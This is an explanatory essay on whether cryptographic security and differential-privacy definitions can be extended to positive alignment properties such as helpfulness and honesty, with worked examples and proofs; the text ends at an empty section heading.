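# Why leakage-style guarantees may not extend to positive alignment properties

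## What is a leakage guarantee, and why might alignment not admit one?

A leakage guarantee is a mathematical limit on how much an outsider can learn by watching a system. Cryptographers use such limits to define secure encryption, and statisticians use them to protect people whose records go into a published data set. AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that act as people intend and in keeping with human values, has nothing as exact. Some cryptographers have therefore asked whether their way of writing definitions would work for alignment too. The main reason for doubt is that encryption only has to prevent something from happening, while an AI assistant has to act on behalf of people who want different things.

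### The encryption game

For most of its history, cryptography had no definition of a secure code, and people trusted schemes that had survived attacks. Rogaway (2004), in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, traces the move to definitions largely to Goldwasser and Micali (1982), *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information*. Goldwasser and Micali objected that a code can be hard to reverse and still reveal a lot about the message. They compared the codes of the day to a handkerchief over the face, which keeps strangers from identifying the wearer but doesn't hide height or hair colour. One use they had in mind was playing cards over the telephone, where a code that hid the card but revealed its suit would ruin the game.

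The definition that grew out of this work is itself a kind of game, between an attacker and a referee. One textbook version, close to the one in LibreTexts' *How to Write a Security Definition*, goes like this:

1. The attacker picks two messages of the same length and hands both to the referee.
2. The referee draws a secret key at random and flips a fair coin.
3. Depending on the coin, the referee encrypts one message or the other and shows the attacker the result, the ciphertext.
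4. The attacker guesses which message it was.

An attacker who never looks at the ciphertext is right half the time. The scheme is secure if no feasible attacker does noticeably better than that:

Pr[the attacker guesses correctly] ≤ 1/2 + ε,

where ε is a very small number. The word "feasible" matters because most practical codes use a short key many times over, and an attacker with unlimited time could simply try every key. Katz and Lindell, in *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, explain a feasible strategy as one that somebody could carry out in a lifetime.

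Letting the attacker choose the messages is deliberately pessimistic, since real eavesdroppers rarely get to choose them. If a scheme withstands an attacker who knows that the message is one of two, it also withstands an attacker who knows less.

An example from Katz and Lindell shows how small a leak the game can detect. Employment contracts are mostly standard text, and often only the salary needs to stay secret. Suppose an encryption scheme hides every digit of the salary but leaks whether it is above $100,000. The attacker submits one contract at $90,000 and another at $110,000, uses the leak to tell which was encrypted, and wins every time. If only one ciphertext in five leaks this, the attacker can guess at random on the rest and be right 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% of the time. The scheme still fails, because that is ten percentage points better than guessing.

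### What goes into an adversarial definition

The encryption game is an example of an adversarial definition, which specifies what an attacker may do, what counts as winning, and what the baseline is. A system is secure under the definition if no allowed attacker beats the baseline by more than a small margin.

The attacker's powers are what it can see and do, and how much computing time it has. Katz and Lindell insist that the definition should limit these powers but assume nothing about how the attacker uses them, because nobody can foresee every strategy. The list of powers can still be incomplete. They describe encryption schemes that were proven secure and then used on smart-cards, where attackers worked out the key by measuring how much electricity the card used. The proofs were sound, but they covered only attackers who couldn't take that measurement.

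A referee must be able to check the winning condition. *How to Define Security for Protocols?* (2008), a set of lecture slides from a cryptology course, calls a security goal well defined if, for any attack, one can tell from externally observable events whether the attack succeeded. In the encryption game, the referee only has to compare the attacker's guess with the coin flip.

The baseline is the success rate an attacker could achieve without the ciphertext. In the game above it is one half, but Goldwasser and Micali stated their condition for the more general case, in which some yes-or-no fact about the message is true with probability p. If nine out of ten messages on a line read "nothing to report", an eavesdropper who always guesses "nothing to report" is right 90% of the time. The code only has to prevent a success rate noticeably above 90%.

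A leakage-style guarantee is an adversarial definition that bounds how much more an observer can learn or do than in some baseline world. Encryption is the oldest example. Some adversarial definitions do not concern what an attacker learns. Rogaway, for example, describes a contest over authenticity in which the attacker wins by forging a message that the receiver accepts as genuine.

Differential privacy is another leakage guarantee. It lets a hospital or census office publish statistics while limiting what they reveal about any one person. Adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any published result by no more than a small fixed factor, so the baseline is the same release without that person. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, present a closely related guessing game for machine learning.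 The attacker chooses all but one item of the training set and names two candidates for the last item. The trainer picks one by a coin flip and trains a model, and the attacker has to guess from the model which one was used. Villa and colleagues point out that this game doesn't test whether the model is any good. A trainer who discarded the data and returned a blank model would pass.

### The argument

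People who work on alignment usually divide the goal into more specific properties. The most familiar is helpfulness, which Villa and colleagues say requires an answer to be both correct and useful. In their example, a user asks "what is my next meeting?" and the system gives the correct but useless reply that it is the one after the current meeting. Harmlessness means, roughly, that the system does not offend, discriminate or spread hate; Villa and colleagues also count wrong answers and leaks of private data as harms. Honesty means that the system does not assert what it represents as false or try to mislead. Good values, the broadest property and the hardest to define, means that the system's choices reflect aims worth having, including in situations for which nobody gave it instructions.

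The case against defining these properties in the cryptographic way has four steps:

1. Secrecy is a *negative* property: a system that does nothing satisfies it.
2. Secrecy is *value-neutral*: one can check it without judging which outcomes are good.
3. Helpfulness, honesty and good values are *positive* and *preference-laden*: a system that does nothing fails them, and nobody can check them without a judgement of what some person or group wants or ought to want.
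4. So the method that defined secrecy does not carry over to them.

An example from LibreTexts illustrates the claim about negativity. A scheme "encrypts" every message as the same string of zeros. The attacker sees zeros however the coin fell, and so guesses right exactly half the time. The scheme is perfectly secret but useless, because the zeros contain no information about the message and the receiver can't recover it even with the key. If the message was one of 2^128 equally likely possibilities, the receiver's chance of guessing it is one in 2^128.

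Katz and Lindell report that when they ask students to define secure encryption, the students tend to suggest, after a few failed attempts, that no attacker should learn anything *meaningful* about the message. But information that is meaningless in one application may be vital in another, and the people who design a code cannot know all its future uses. The accepted definition therefore drops the word "meaningful" and requires that no attacker learn any function of the message, whether or not anybody cares about it. Nobody then has to rank secrets by importance, although it is open to dispute whether this makes secrecy as value-neutral as it looks.

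A system can prevent leakage by protecting everything, but helpfulness seems to have no equivalent fallback. An assistant that stays silent doesn't help, and neither does one that gives everyone every possible answer, which is the obvious analogue of protecting everything. Two people can also type the same question and want different replies.

Villa and colleagues still wrote down a game for helpfulness and harmlessness, and their attempt makes it easier to see where the judgement enters. In a simple version, the attacker studies the trained model, then chooses the user's request and its background material. The attacker wins if the system's answer fails a test φ, which stands for "correct, useful and harmless". The baseline is the system's failure rate when nobody is attacking it. If the baseline is 5% and an attacker can raise the failure rate to 12%, the attacker's advantage is seven percentage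 points.

This has all the parts of an adversarial definition, but Villa and colleagues take φ as given and say that it is not implementable. Neither correctness nor usefulness has an algorithmic definition in a system with so many purposes, and usefulness has to be judged by an end user. Users, developers and regulators may also disagree about what φ should accept. A developer could even adopt objectives under which "elephants can fly" is an approved answer, and a system that gave that answer would then count as meeting its goals. The referee therefore has to make a subjective judgment, whereas the encryption game only required comparing two bits.

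Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who co-authored the 1982 definition, has voiced a similar doubt. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (December 2025) reports that she was at first interested in applying cryptographic tools to alignment. She cites Wikipedia's definition of alignment, "aligning with human values", and says she doesn't know what that means, since "human values seem to be a moving target". She made this remark to a journalist and did not develop it. It could mean that values change over time, or that nobody could write them down even at a single moment, and those are different obstacles.

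### Two distinctions, not one

According to the magazine, Goldwasser wanted to prevent models from generating bad information. That is a negative aim, and a model that generates nothing achieves it. The difficulty is entirely in deciding what counts as "bad". Her doubt therefore supports the four-step argument's claim that alignment requires a value judgement, but not its other claim about alignment, that the system must act.

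The argument treats being negative and being value-neutral together, because secrecy happens to be both while helpfulness is neither. But a property can be negative without being value-neutral, or value-neutral without being negative.

| | Value-neutral: checkable without judging what is good | Preference-laden: checkable only with such a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Negative:** a system that does nothing passes | Secrecy | Harmlessness |
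| **Positive:** a system that does nothing fails | Correct decryption | Helpfulness |

Correct decryption is the requirement that the receiver gets the message back. LibreTexts states it in one line: for every key k and every message m,

Pr[Dec(k, Enc(k, m)) = m] = 1,

where Enc encrypts and Dec decrypts. The all-zeros scheme fails this, so the property is positive, yet checking it takes no opinion about whether the message deserved to arrive. LibreTexts keeps the requirement apart from security, on the ground that it matters even when there is no attacker. The two are in fact independent. A scheme that sends every message unaltered decrypts perfectly and keeps nothing secret, which is the all-zeros scheme's failing turned inside out.

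Harmlessness is the opposite case. A system that never answers is harmless, since it insults nobody and gives no one instructions for a weapon. This assumes that harm means only harm caused by the system's own output. Failing to give someone a warning they needed might also count as harm. When a system does answer, someone has to judge whether the answer is harmful.

Separating the distinctions reveals a gap in the four steps. The conclusion requires assuming that the cryptographic method depends on negativity, value-neutrality, or both, and these assumptions have different consequences. If the method needs only a negative property, meaning one that inaction satisfies, then it should be able to handle harmlessness but not correct decryption. If it needs only a value-neutral winning condition, meaning one that a referee can check without taking sides, then correct decryption is a natural candidate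 and harmlessness is the problem. Helpfulness is a problem under either assumption, but for different reasons, and solving one problem would not solve the other. Good values, as the argument describes them, belong in the same category as helpfulness.

Honesty also falls there in the argument, but that placement is disputable. If honesty means not deceiving, it is a negative property, because a system that says nothing tells no lies. If it also means telling people what they need to know, silence can be a failure and the property is positive. The definition also affects which column honesty belongs in. A referee could seemingly settle whether a statement matches the facts, or what the system internally represents as true, without consulting anybody's preferences, but whether an omission was misleading depends on what the listener cared about.

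## Why can secrecy be defined without asking what anyone wants?

Cryptographers can define secrecy without asking what anyone wants because they protect every fact about a message, important or not. They also compare what an observer can do after seeing the encrypted message with what the same observer could have done without it, so nobody has to decide how much the observer ought to know. Differential privacy keeps the comparison but can't protect every fact, because people publish statistics to inform others. Most doubts about whether privacy is value-neutral come from leaving some facts unprotected.

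### Protecting facts that nobody cares about

The 1982 definition covers every yes-or-no fact that is easy to compute from the message, including some that interest nobody. Goldwasser and Micali's examples include whether the message, written in zeros and ones, contains an odd number of ones.

The definition excluded most public-key codes of the day. RSA and similar schemes converted each message into one fixed ciphertext, using a function that anyone could compute but only the key holder could reverse. Because the message determines the ciphertext, "this message encrypts to an even number" is a fact about the message, and anyone who sees the ciphertext can learn it from the last digit. So no scheme of this kind is secure under the definition, however hard the function is to reverse. Goldwasser and Micali fixed this by making encryption random, so that each message has many possible ciphertexts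 and fresh coin tosses pick one each time.

The definition makes no exceptions for harmless facts, such as whether a ciphertext is even, which may not matter to anyone. It also makes no assumptions about what people write to each other. *Probabilistic Encryption*, the later journal version of Goldwasser and Micali's work, points out that their approach imposes no probability structure on the messages, whereas earlier security arguments needed one.

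### The simulator

This work produced a guarantee called semantic security, which means that whatever an observer can feasibly work out about a message from its ciphertext, the observer could also have worked out without it. The case without the ciphertext is hypothetical, so it needs a precise definition. Cryptographers define it by imagining a second program, the simulator, which has to work out the same things without seeing the ciphertext.

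Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, explain it with an eavesdropper who already knows that a message says either "dog" or "cat". The eavesdropper sees the ciphertext and guesses. The simulator has the same background knowledge, sees nothing, and also guesses. The scheme is semantically secure if every eavesdropper has a simulator that does essentially as well:

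Pr[eavesdropper finds f(m) from the background and Enc(m)] − Pr[simulator finds f(m) from the background alone] ≤ ε,

where m is the message, f(m) is any fact about it, and ε is a very small number.

The simulator makes up a key, encrypts a string of zeros as long as the real message, runs the eavesdropper's own program on the result, and returns the program's output. Suppose the program is right 70% of the time when given the real ciphertext. If it is also right 70% of the time when given the fake one, the real ciphertext didn't help, and the 70% came from background knowledge.

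Suppose instead that the program is right only 50% of the time on the fake. Then an attacker can use it to win the guessing game more often than chance. The attacker submits two messages, m and a string of zeros, and runs the program on the ciphertext it gets back. It answers "m" if the program outputs the correct fact about m, which the attacker knows because it chose m, and "zeros" otherwise. The attacker is right 70% of the time when the referee encrypted m and 50% of the time when the referee encrypted the zeros. Overall it wins 60% of the games, which a scheme that is secure in the guessing game doesn't allow. So a scheme that passes the guessing game also has a simulator.

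The converse also holds, so the two definitions are equivalent. Lecture notes from Boston University credit Goldwasser and Micali with the proof and remark that the result surprises many people. Other definitions of secure encryption have also turned out to be equivalent. This is some evidence that the definition doesn't depend on one group's taste, since people who started from different intuitions about secrecy ended up with the same set of secure schemes.

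Lindell's *How To Simulate It* (2017) lists two uses of the idea outside encryption: zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a checker that a claim is true without revealing anything else, and multiparty computation, in which several people compute a joint result from private inputs. In each case, the argument for secrecy is that a program without the secret could have produced what the observer saw.

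### No single output is a leak

If the message and the ciphertext are both 0000, the scheme could be one that always outputs zeros or one that sends every message unaltered. Telling them apart requires knowing what the ciphertext would have been if the message had been 1011.

Secrecy depends on how a system's possible runs compare with each other. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2010) gave requirements of this kind their name. A hyperproperty holds or fails for the whole set of runs a system could produce, whereas an ordinary property holds or fails for each run separately. Correct decryption is an ordinary property, because one garbled decrypted message is enough to refute it.

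Secrecy can be defined without asking what anyone wants largely because the definition rests on a comparison. If no output is a leak by itself, no one has to judge whether an output is good or bad. The helpfulness test φ that Villa and colleagues use, by contrast, applies to one answer at a time.

The drawback is that nobody can confirm secrecy by inspecting what a system has sent. Dwork and Roth describe the trouble this causes in data analysis. Differential privacy is a property of a procedure, but many analysts begin a project by looking at the data, and nobody can prove anything about a procedure that hasn't been specified.

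### A bound for every goal at once

Differential privacy compares two versions of a data set, x and y, which differ by one person's record. Let M be the procedure that turns the data into a published result, with some randomness along the way. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(y) ∈ S].

At ε = 0 the factor e^ε is 1, and the person's record makes no difference. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1. The bound also holds with x and y swapped, so the record can't make any result much less likely either.

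The oldest example is a survey technique from 1965 called randomized response, which social scientists use to ask about embarrassing or illegal behaviour. Each participant flips a coin in private. If it lands tails, they answer truthfully. If it lands heads, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A person whose true answer is "yes" therefore says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and a person whose true answer is "no" says "yes" with probability 1/4.

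Researchers can still estimate the share of people who have broken the law. If 200 people in a group of 1,000 have done so, the expected number of "yes" replies is 150 from them and 200 from everyone else, or 350 in all. Doubling the fraction of "yes" replies and subtracting one half gives 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, which is the true share. But no single reply proves whether that person broke the law, since the coins could have produced it.

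Changing one person's true answer changes the chance of any reply by a factor of at most (3/4)/(1/4) = 3. The survey is therefore differentially private with ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. Suppose an employer gets hold of the replies and fines everyone who said "yes" $1,000:

| True answer | Chance of replying "yes" | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| No | 1/4 | $250 |
| Yes | 3/4 | $750 |

Having something to hide triples the expected loss, and the definition guarantees that no employer, whatever its policy, could do worse than triple it.

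Dwork and Roth prove this in general. They first show that nothing anyone does with a published result can increase the factor. Suppose people react to the result according to some rule. Any given reaction happens exactly when the result falls in some set T, and the definition already bounds the probability of T. So the factor e^ε applies to fines, insurance decisions, newspaper stories and any other consequence, as long as whoever reacts has no separate access to the private data.

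Now let u(a) be a person's utility if the future event a happens. A utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes that stands for what someone wants, and this one must never be negative. Write Pr_x[a] for the probability of a when the person's record is in the data and Pr_y[a] for the probability when it isn't. Then

E_x[u] = Σ u(a) · Pr_x[a] ≤ Σ u(a) · e^ε · Pr_y[a] = e^ε · E_y[u].

The middle step replaces each probability with its upper bound. The same argument in the other direction gives E_x[u] ≥ e^−ε · E_y[u]. Including the record therefore changes expected utility by at most a factor of e^ε.

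The bound can fail if u takes negative values. Suppose an outcome brings either a gain or a loss of $100, that the two are equally likely when the person's record is left out, and that including the record raises the chance of a loss from 1/2 to 3/4. The expected value falls from zero to −$50, which no multiplicative bound allows, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. The bound still applies to the expected gain and the expected loss separately, which is why the survey example counts only losses.

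Apart from that condition, the proof assumes nothing about u. Dwork and Roth stress that the promise holds for any utility function, and simultaneously for people whose utility functions have nothing in common. A participant who fears losing a job and one who would enjoy the publicity get the same guarantee, and the statistician doesn't need to know which is which. Differential privacy is neutral in the sense that one inequality covers everything people could want.

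But the inequality also limits how much anyone can benefit. Dwork and Roth phrase the promise to a participant as "You will not be affected, adversely or otherwise". The guarantee can cover every goal because it leaves each person's prospects almost where they would have been anyway. That is a good promise to make to a survey participant, but it would be useless as a definition of help, because someone who asks for help wants their prospects to change.

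### Why the baseline has to be relative

Differential privacy takes as its baseline the same release without one person's record, because no useful database can achieve the more natural goal, a direct counterpart of semantic security. The statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that goal in 1977: nobody should learn anything about an individual from a statistical database that they couldn't have learned without access to it. Dwork (2006) showed that it was unachievable in *Differential Privacy*.

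Her example concerns the height of Terry Gross, an American radio presenter. Suppose Gross's exact height is sensitive, and a database publishes the average heights of women of different nationalities. Someone who has heard that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can work out her exact height from the published average, though the remark alone reveals little. This happens whether or not Gross is in the database, so removing her record wouldn't have protected her.

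The example looks like an unlucky coincidence. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, proved that a suitable remark exists for practically any useful release and any definition of a privacy breach. Their construction assumes somebody who knows the data and wants to leak a secret:

1. The leaker picks a secret from the database, such as whether Mr Smith has a certain disease.
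2. The leaker works out the useful facts that the release will teach its readers and that they couldn't have predicted.
3. From those facts the leaker distils a string of zeros and ones that looks random to anyone who hasn't seen the release.
4. The leaker uses the string to scramble the secret and passes the scrambled version on as a tip.

A simple example of such a tip is "Smith has the disease if the published number of patients is even, and doesn't if it is odd." If even and odd are equally likely, the tip alone gives no information about Smith. But the number that makes the published table useful also decodes the tip, so anyone who has both learns whether Smith has the disease.

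Dwork and Naor measure the damage with a simulator. One program gets the tip and the release, the other gets the tip alone, and the gap between their chances of exposing the secret is at least

1 − (γ + μ + η + 2^−ℓ).

Here γ is the chance that the database contains no secret of the right length, μ is a bound on the chance of exposing a secret from the release without any tip, η measures how far the distilled string falls short of true randomness, and ℓ is the length of the secret in bits. If the first three are 1% each and the secret is 20 bits long, the gap is about 97 percentage points. Publishing only approximate figures doesn't prevent this, since Dwork and Naor give a version with error correction that works on noisy answers.

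They concede that their leaker is "arguably contrived", and say that the result is no reason to give up on privacy. The theorem rules out only one way of defining it. The theorem also applies to any kind of secret, provided that it is hard to guess without the data and possible to find with them. So a more careful list of sensitive facts would not have made Dalenius's goal achievable.

The theorem doesn't apply to encryption because the receiver and the eavesdropper are different people, and only the receiver has the key. A ciphertext can therefore be useful to the receiver, while Dwork observes that by definition it has no utility to the eavesdropper. With a statistical database, the analyst who is supposed to learn from the data is also the person who might misuse it, so no key can separate the two roles.

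AI models that answer questions for the public are in the same position, because the user is both customer and possible attacker. Villa and colleagues argue that a model would be less useful if it had to keep its training data secret from its users. They also report a formal conflict between existing approaches to training-data confidentiality and completeness, their term for a system doing what it should when nobody attacks it. They recommend that developers leave private data out of the training set, or train on it only for users who have permission to see it. The second option separates the receiver from the eavesdropper again.

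Differential privacy is a response to the impossibility result. It guarantees that any output would have been almost as likely without a given person's record, though the output may still reveal something harmful. Dwork and Roth give the example of a study which finds that smoking causes cancer. An insurer reads the study and raises the premiums of a man it knows to be a smoker. He is worse off and others know more about him than before, but his privacy is intact under the definition because the study would have reached the same conclusion without him.

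### Usefulness as a separate requirement

A database that always returns a blank page satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0, and so does one that returns only random noise. Dwork and Naor make the same point before presenting their theorem, and they need a formal notion of usefulness just to state it. In their example, published averages can reveal Terry Gross's height, but her height stays private if nobody publishes them.

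Privacy researchers therefore prove two things about a method: that it is private, and that its results are close to the truth. The standard method for publishing a count is to add random noise from the Laplace distribution, with a typical size of 1/ε. Adding or removing one person changes a count by at most one, and noise of this size hides such a change. Dwork and Roth apply the method to counts of 10,000 first names in a national census of more than 300 million people. At ε = 1, there is a 95% chance that every count is within about 12 of the true figure.

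That second guarantee depends on which question is asked. "Close to the truth" means close to the true number of people with each name, which would be no use to a researcher who wanted to know how names run in families. For choices that aren't naturally numerical, Dwork and Roth describe the exponential mechanism, which takes a scoring rule as an input and makes high-scoring options more likely than low-scoring ones. An analyst can use any score that one person's record can't change by much, and the privacy proof holds regardless of which options score highly. Some simple kinds of query even have mechanisms that are optimal for every data user, but that is a separate theorem about usefulness, not part of the privacy definition.

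Usefulness also affects ε. In encryption, ε can be so small that its exact value never matters, but in differential privacy an ε that small would make the results useless. Replacing all the people in a data set of 1,000 takes 1,000 removals and 1,000 additions, and each of them can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most e^ε. If ε were one in a million, the whole replacement would change it by a factor of at most e^0.002, or about 1.002. The probability of each result would then be almost the same whoever was in the data, and readers could learn almost nothing from the results. So ε has to be large enough that its value matters, and somebody has to choose it.

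### Disputes over what the definition leaves out

The case for neutrality so far is strong, but critics have found several places where the definition already includes a judgement about what people want, or ought to want, before anyone runs the procedure.

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, holds that a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of the setting in which people shared the information. On this account, which she calls contextual integrity, privacy is not mainly about how much other people learn. A patient expects a doctor to discuss test results with a specialist but not with the patient's employer. The specialist and the employer would learn the same thing, so a bound on the quantity of information can't separate the two cases. Dwork and Naor credit conversations with Nissenbaum for inspiring their interest in privacy, but their definition doesn't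 include such norms.

Defenders of the mathematical approach can fairly answer part of this. Norms that sort facts into sensitive and ordinary are unreliable, because ordinary facts can reveal sensitive ones. Dwork and Roth describe a Mr T who buys bread regularly for years and then almost stops. An analyst might conclude that he has type 2 diabetes, and that conclusion would harm him whether or not it is correct. Nobody listing sensitive purchases would have thought to include bread, but a guarantee that protects every fact covers it anyway.

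These definitions don't specify who should receive the information. In encryption, the people who set up the system decide who gets a key. In a statistical release, they decide whom to trust with the raw data. These are decisions about appropriate flows in Nissenbaum's sense, and both definitions take them as given. A scheme that sends a patient's file under perfect encryption to an employer who holds the key meets the definition of secrecy, since no one else can read the file.

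Language models make the problem harder. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown et al., 2022) argues that differential privacy makes narrow assumptions about data that don't fit natural language or the social norms around it. It concludes that developers should train language models on text that people explicitly produced for public use. Suppose ten people each mention a friend's illness in an email, and a developer protects each email with ε = 1. The guarantee holds for each email, but the friend's secret is in all ten. Removing all ten can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000, so the guarantee gives the friend very little protection.

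A version of the same difficulty arises in ordinary statistical tables. *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (Kifer and Machanavajjhala, 2011) showed that no method can guarantee both privacy and usefulness without assumptions about how the data were generated, mainly because people's data can be correlated. For example, an infection might reach either everyone or no one in a household of five, and a clinic might publish a noisy count of infections with ε = 0.5. Removing the father's record changes the true count by at most one, so it changes the probability of any published count by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.6. But whether the father is ill changes the true count by five, so the published count can favour one answer over the other by a factor of up to e^2.5, or about 12. A neighbour who knows how the infection spreads can therefore learn much more about him than ε = 0.5 suggests.

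A supporter of differential privacy can reply that this case resembles the smoker's. The neighbour would have learned most of it from the other four records, so the father's own participation did little harm. That is correct, but it shows that the definition assumes a participant may reasonably complain only about the effects of their own record, and not about what others can infer from their relatives or from facts about the whole population. Many people would accept that view for the smoking study but hesitate over the household, and they cannot settle where to draw the line by calculation.

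### Choosing the unit and the number

Anyone who applies differential privacy has to state what one "record" is. Dwork and Roth discuss a social network, in which the unit could be a person together with all their friendships, or a single friendship. Protecting whole persons is safer, but it may require so much noise that nothing useful remains. Dwork and Roth support the weaker choice with a sensible judgement about what people typically want to hide. Someone may not mind if the world learns that most of their friends live in the same city, but may mind very much if it learns about one intimate friend or one prospective employer. Protecting single friendships is then enough if the person has fewer than about 1/ε such sensitive contacts (ten at ε = 0.1).

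The choice of ε raises similar questions. Privacy losses accumulate when someone appears in many data sets. Dwork and Roth calculate that keeping a person's total loss at ε = 1, with near certainty, over a lifetime in 10,000 databases would limit each database to ε = 1/801, which for a single count means noise of around 800 people. They call this too strict for practice. Allowing a new ε for every query would be too weak. They suggest that a limit for each study or each researcher might make sense, though someone would then have to decide what a study is and who is a researcher. They also suggest a public register in which organisations would declare how much privacy loss they cause, with fines for those that cause far too much.

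Practice has been looser than the theory. The University of Washington's *Lecture 26 differential privacy* mentions budgets of 2, 4 and 8 for single features of an application. At ε = 8 the factor is about 2,980, so the chance of an event could rise from one in 10,000 to almost 30%. A company can truthfully advertise such a system as differentially private, but the guarantee alone gives its customers very little protection.

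A common relaxation involves another judgement, because it adds a small number δ to the right-hand side of the formula, which lets the bound fail on rare occasions. If δ is about one divided by the number of people in the data, a method that publishes one randomly chosen person's complete record can qualify, since each person's risk is small. Dwork and Roth warn against values of that size. They say the view that exposing just a few people is acceptable has some merit and involves a social judgement about costs and benefits, but they worry that the unusual people in a data set may be those who need privacy most.

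The 2020 United States census turned these choices into a public dispute. In getAbstract's *When You Talk to People About Fairness, the Conversation Immediately Becomes Political*, an interview from before the release, Aaron Roth explains that the law had always required the Census Bureau to protect privacy but had never defined exactly what that meant. In earlier decades the Bureau swapped some families between neighbourhoods before computing its statistics and kept the details secret, so outsiders couldn't tell how accurate the figures were. With differential privacy, it would compute the figures exactly, add noise, and publish the method. Roth expected that if this succeeded, it would be much easier to write such techniques into privacy law.

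Others thought the noise damaged the data. Census figures determine electoral districts and the distribution of public money, and in 2021 the state of Alabama went to court to stop the Bureau from using the method. The risk was greatest for small places, because the amount of noise added to a count doesn't depend on the population. If an agency spreads a total of ε = 1 over 100 overlapping counts, each count needs noise of around 100 people, which is negligible in a city of a million but makes the figure for a village of 80 meaningless. The Washington slides list a related problem under fairness, which is that differential privacy hides the contribution of small groups by design, and it is hard to do that without leaving minorities out. How much accuracy a village should give up for its residents' privacy is a question about values, and checking whether the Bureau's procedure satisfied the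 formula could not settle it.

A broader criticism applies to encryption too. In *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2015), Rogaway argued that cryptography is a political tool because it rearranges power by determining who can do what. A code that keeps a message from the police has consequences that some people welcome and others deplore. He is right about the consequences, but the neutrality at issue here concerns only how one checks a property, so a police officer and a dissident can agree that a code is secure even if they disagree about whether it should exist.

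### Values as parameters

The most promising way to defend neutrality is to accept most of this but argue that values enter only once, when somebody fixes the unit, the size of ε and the list of people who may see the raw data. On this view, checking the guarantee after that is a matter of mathematics. Michael Kearns, Roth's co-author and the other person in the getAbstract interview, divides the work similarly for fairness. He says the people with a stake in an application decide whom to protect and how, and the scientists then build that decision into the algorithm.

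The defence requires few decisions, and an organisation can make them in public before it knows which individuals will gain or lose. Someone who thinks ε = 8 is reckless can still agree with others on what it means and verify that a system achieves it.

Privacy and helpfulness differ in how much their parameters contain. Values enter the helpfulness game once, as they do in privacy, when somebody fixes the test φ. The attacker's advantage is then an ordinary probability. But a privacy parameter is only a number and a rule for which data sets count as neighbours, with no reference to any particular output, whereas φ has to determine whether every possible answer to every request is good enough. Fixing φ in advance means making all of those judgements in advance, or appointing someone to make them later.

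Privacy definitions are therefore only partly neutral. They rest on value judgements, which in the household and census cases decided who was protected and who bore the burden. But these judgements are short enough to write down, and none of them requires anyone to judge whether an output was wanted. In the same interview, Roth calls differential privacy "kind of the right definition" and says that fairness will always have several competing definitions, however mature the field becomes.

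## Can a system be guaranteed to help, whatever its user wants?

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can improve or worsen anyone's prospects, whatever they want. A matching guarantee of help would require a system to leave every user at least as well off as some baseline, whatever the user wants. Only a system that reproduces the baseline exactly can meet this requirement. A useful guarantee becomes possible if all users prefer changes in the same direction, or if the system receives each user's preferences as an input. In both cases, somebody must supply information about what people want.

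### Opposite preferences

Let S be the system and B the baseline, each of which produces outcomes with certain probabilities. For a person with utility function u, let E_S[u] and E_B[u] be the expected utilities under S and B. Suppose E_S[u] ≥ E_B[u] for every possible u.

1. Take any utility function u. By assumption, E_S[u] ≥ E_B[u].
2. The function −u is also a utility function. It belongs to someone who wants exactly the opposite, and the assumption covers that person too, so E_S[−u] ≥ E_B[−u]. Multiplying by −1 gives E_S[u] ≤ E_B[u].
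3. The two inequalities together give E_S[u] = E_B[u], so nobody gains anything.
4. Now let u be 1 if some event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The expected value of u is then the probability of that event, so every event is exactly as likely under S as under B.

Suppose a host serves tea or coffee with equal chance, and a new system serves tea 90% of the time. For someone who values tea at 1 and coffee at 0, the expected value rises from 0.5 to 0.9, while someone with the opposite taste loses the same amount. Because probabilities add up to one, a system that makes one outcome more likely must make another less likely, and some users may prefer the outcome that became less likely.

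The utility bound in differential privacy applied only to utilities that are never negative, but the same restriction doesn't make it possible to guarantee help to every user. If u always lies between 0 and 1, then so does 1 − u, and the proof works with 1 − u in place of −u. Allowing small losses doesn't help much either, because if no user with a utility between 0 and 1 may lose more than 0.05, then no such user can gain more than 0.05. The host can then serve tea at most 55% of the time.

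The person described by −u may be rare, since hardly anyone who asks for directions wants to get lost. That is a good reason to exclude some utility functions, but the tea example needs only two ordinary people. Users of an AI assistant also disagree about ordinary matters, such as how blunt criticism should be or whether a film review should reveal the ending.

### When everyone wants the same direction

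The proof fails if everyone agrees which way is better, even if they disagree about how much better. Suppose parcels take one, two or three days, and a new system changes the probabilities:

| Parcel arrives | Baseline | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Within one day | 20% | 30% |
| Within two days | 60% | 80% |
| Within three days | 100% | 100% |

For someone who needs the parcel within one day, the chance of getting it in time rises by ten percentage points. For someone who needs it within two days, it rises by twenty. Every other preference for earlier delivery is a weighted sum of deadlines like these. For example, a customer might value delivery on day one at $10, on day two at $6 and on day three at nothing. That is the same as valuing "within one day" at $4 and "within two days" at $6, so the customer gains 4 × 0.1 + 6 × 0.2 = $1.60 on average.

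Economists call this relation first-order stochastic dominance. A system dominates the baseline if, for every threshold, its chance of doing at least that well is no lower than the baseline's. Everyone who prefers earlier parcels is then at least as well off with the system. The function −u is no longer a counterexample, because it describes someone who prefers later parcels, whom the guarantee doesn't cover.

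A referee can check dominance without knowing how much any customer values speed. But somebody has to know that customers want speed, and a customer who is away until the third day may not. Dominance is also much harder to achieve when outcomes differ in several ways. If the new system is faster but more expensive, some customers will prefer the old one. Answers from an AI assistant differ in accuracy, length, tone and caution, and people who agree about accuracy may have opposite preferences about the other three.

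### One statistic for every reader

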